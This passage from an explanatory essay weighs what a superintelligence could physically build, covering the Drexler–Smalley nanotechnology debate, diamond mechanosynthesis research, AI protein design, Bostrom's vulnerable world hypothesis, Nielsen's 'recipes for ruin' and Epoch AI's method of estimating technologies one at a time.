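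### Fingers, water and the right reaction

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, was Drexler's most prominent critic. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his 2001 claim that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world". He argued that a machine would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off.

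As that book points out, these objections apply to mechanosynthesis, not to self-replication, which bacteria achieve without such fingers. Drexler replied similarly in the letters that Baum published, writing that enzymes and ribosomes position reactive molecules without gripping each atom and that his machines would do the same.

Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If the machines worked without water, he said, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that nobody had seen. Drexler replied that his factories would use conveyors, not enzymes, to bring molecules together, and that holding the molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley still objected that pushing two molecules together will cause some reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the list of reactions that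 work reliably would be "very, very short".

Both of Smalley's more sweeping claims were wrong. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in solvents with hardly any water. In 2008, a team in Japan used the tip of a microscope to place individual silicon atoms on a surface at room temperature, which is close to what he had said fingers could never do. The team took an hour and a half to write the letters "Si" with 12 atoms. Drexler's design assumes about a million operations per second, which is several hundred million times the team's rate.

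His point about the short list has held up better. To build a useful machine, engineers would need a large set of reactions that all work reliably on the same material. Drexler's general argument doesn't supply such a set, but his opponents haven't shown that none exists. Whether one does depends on the details of particular molecules, which are hard to calculate because of the many-electron problem.

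### The attempt to build with diamond

titotal's 2023 post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, named after a phrase of Yudkowsky's, describes researchers' attempts to work out those details. In the early 2000s Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly everyone in the group worked on theory.

One of their papers analyses a tool that places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface:

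1. The tool holds the pair of atoms between two atoms of germanium.
2. It moves down until the pair also bonds to the diamond. This releases about 3 electronvolts, so it happens readily.
3. The tool pulls away, which takes about 5 electronvolts. The pair is supposed to stay behind.

The last step is the difficult one, because the pair has slightly less energy if it comes away with the tool. In the paper's simulations, the germanium tool failed four times out of five. In a later, more advanced simulation, it worked every time. titotal finds this surprising, though one commenter replies that the atoms' random motion could favour the higher-energy outcome. Tools that touched each other could also fuse.

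The only experimental group in the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Imaging the atoms on the right kind of diamond surface is so hard that apparently only one group had ever done it, and without an image nobody can tell whether the tool has worked. The group switched to silicon and used a tip to flip atoms on its surface back and forth.

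titotal guesses that molecular manufacturing is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. That figure says little about a superintelligence. It describes a field with almost no researchers, and titotal's discussion of AI covers only the next decade or so and assumes there is no intelligence explosion. A large human programme might be much faster too. Commenters noted that two or three private companies were still working on the idea.

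How much of the 60 years would be spent thinking remains in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares call the task "mostly" a cognitive challenge and expect only a short phase of testing. titotal expects experiments and their mishaps to take up most of the time. A machine that thinks instantly would still need 6 years if unavoidable laboratory work takes up a tenth of the time, and 30 years if it takes up half. The Nottingham group's experience supports titotal, since the obstacle that ended the diamond work had not come up in the group's calculations. But a superintelligence that had read about the problem could start with silicon or something else.

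### Designing proteins

Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineers begin with proteins, and Yudkowsky and Soares favour the same route. Cells already make proteins from genetic instructions, so a designer only has to supply the instructions. Protein design has advanced much faster than work on diamond.

In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington created Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a shape never seen in nature. For years afterwards, finding a new protein that would stick to a chosen target could require testing tens of thousands of designs. AI has since reduced that number. Baker's group reported in 2023 that about 19 per cent of the designs it tested from the program RFdiffusion stuck to their targets. For BindCraft, a program published in 2025, the rate ranged from 10 to 100 per cent, depending on the target. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis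 Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins.

Protein designers have also moved from designing shapes to designing functions. In 2025 Baker's group described new enzymes that break a common type of chemical bond. Their structures matched the designs to within the width of an atom, but the enzymes were much slower than the best natural ones. The group had earlier designed protein axles that turn inside protein rings, but nothing powers them, so they turn only through random motion. Designed proteins can also steer the growth of calcium carbonate, the mineral in seashells, which is a small step towards using proteins to build other materials.

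These proteins show that a designer can make kinds of protein that evolution never produced, as Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, and that AI can learn to design things without solving the underlying equations. But none of them can place carbon atoms on diamond. AI also had an unusual advantage with proteins, because AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that people had spent about fifty years measuring, and no comparable collection exists for mechanosynthesis.

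### Easy nukes and recipes for ruin

Self-copying factories would be complicated. Some writers worry more about something simple and destructive that the known laws allow and nobody has yet noticed.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an alternative history in which Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. No government could keep that secret or confiscate all the glass. In reality a nuclear weapon requires materials that are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that when Szilard first thought of a chain reaction, so Bostrom concludes that we were lucky.

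His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing and cooperation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

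In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could follow some simple recipe that would destroy the world. He calls such instructions "recipes for ruin". The question is about physics and existing technology, so people can discuss it without first agreeing on what an AI could do. If such a recipe exists, they can then ask whether a superintelligence would find it.

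A small trigger can release a large amount of stored energy, as a match does in a dry forest, so conservation of energy doesn't rule out large effects from small actions. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and one strong spark with a little added oxygen could set the deserts alight. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry.

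The magnesium planet shows that a civilisation can live with such a danger without knowing it, but not that ours does. The Earth's surface has been in contact with oxygen for more than two billion years, so most of what could burn easily has already burned, apart from living things and what they leave behind.

Nielsen also considers Ice-9, a fictional form of ice that stays solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more Ice-9. The usual argument against it, as with polywater, is that if it were possible, it would have spread through the world's water long ago. Nielsen objects that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a minute fraction of the arrangements would have arisen by chance in billions of years, whereas someone who understood water could search deliberately. The more stable crystal form of the drug ritonavir took years to appear.

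In 2018 Edgar Engel and colleagues searched for possible forms of ice by calculating the energies of 74,963 structures, drawn from more than five million networks. They found nearly all the known forms and 34 promising new ones, but nothing like Ice-9. Water is a small molecule that chemists can model well, so this is fairly good evidence that Ice-9 is impossible. Nobody can run such a search for every substance that a chemist might invent.

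The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or similar means. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the danger is already growing, but it is weaker against Bostrom's urn, because a black ball need not follow a trend. Data on explosives from before 1945 would not have revealed the atomic bomb, and Admiral William Leahy, an expert on chemical explosives, told President Truman that the bomb would never go off.

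In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen suggests that intuitions here depend on training, because physicists and chemists have seen how much lies hidden in matter, while economists have less sense of this. He adds that the danger of a recipe depends on circumstances as well as physical law. For example, a germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. He worries most about recipes that no defence could stop.

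His own estimate, that people will probably discover recipes for ruin one day, is an educated guess. Evidence is hard to get because a detailed example would be dangerous, and because any example that people can work out today doesn't need a superintelligence. The known laws neither guarantee that such recipes exist nor rule them all out. They do rule out some, including the one in Bostrom's story, because a battery gives each electron far too little energy to disturb a nucleus.

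### Would the inventions look familiar?

Some people find the physical limits reassuring. A superintelligence would need energy, materials and a way to get rid of heat, just as we do, so they think its inventions might look like better versions of ours. They point to AlphaZero, a chess program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned without studying human games and became far stronger than any person, yet it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries.

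Go, which has far more possible positions than chess, supports this view less well. After similar programs mastered it, professionals began playing early corner moves that their teachers had called mistakes. Engineering offers far more options than either game, and nobody has written a complete list of them.

A superintelligence's designs are most likely to look familiar where existing designs are already near a limit and only a few features matter. Dolphins and extinct marine reptiles evolved similar shapes because water resists all swimmers in the same way. A superintelligence's ship would probably have a recognisable hull, and its solar power station would still have to cover a large area. But Feynman's estimate leaves room for a five-million-fold improvement in computer memory, and there is no reason to expect a device that much better to resemble a present-day chip.

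A device can serve a familiar purpose by an unfamiliar method, as Thompson's circuit did. The Stanford panel cools buildings, as an air conditioner does, but someone who knew only air conditioners would probably mistake the panel for a mirror.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Most arguments about what a superintelligence could build treat "advanced technology" as a single thing. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a more useful approach. The research group complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It suggests three steps:

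1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Engineers have sometimes made good predictions of this sort from known physics. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can reach:

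final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

To reach orbit, a rocket needs enough fuel to change its speed by about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and drag. Burning hydrogen with oxygen can produce exhaust moving at about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to start with about 8 times its final mass. With gunpowder, whose exhaust moves at about 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is around 12,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuels might work and gunpowder would not, 41 years before the first rocket reached space.

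Epoch AI also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed communication satellites about 19 years before they worked as he described. He was right about their purpose but expected them to be large space stations with crews. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that a list of failed predictions might look much worse. The Nanofactory Collaboration's schedule is one such failed prediction.

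Epoch AI responds to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by suggesting we model something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could develop a technology within a few years, a superintelligence could too. Their failure wouldn't show that a superintelligence would also fail, because it might use an approach that none of them would think of.

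Epoch AI knows of only one public study that follows the whole procedure. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour, and found that it could double in size within weeks. Solar power suits the method because engineers already know how to make every part. An estimate for mechanosynthesis would depend on how many reactions work and how many experiments it takes to find them, and nobody knows either number. The estimate might range from a few years to never, but making it would still identify the experiments most worth doing, such as testing whether a tool can place two carbon atoms on diamond a thousand times in a row.

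The procedure can't cover Bostrom's black balls, since someone has to name a technology before estimating how long it would take. It is much better suited to proposals people already argue about, such as nanofactories. For those, a range of dates with stated assumptions would be easier to check than a general claim that a superintelligence could build anything physics allows.
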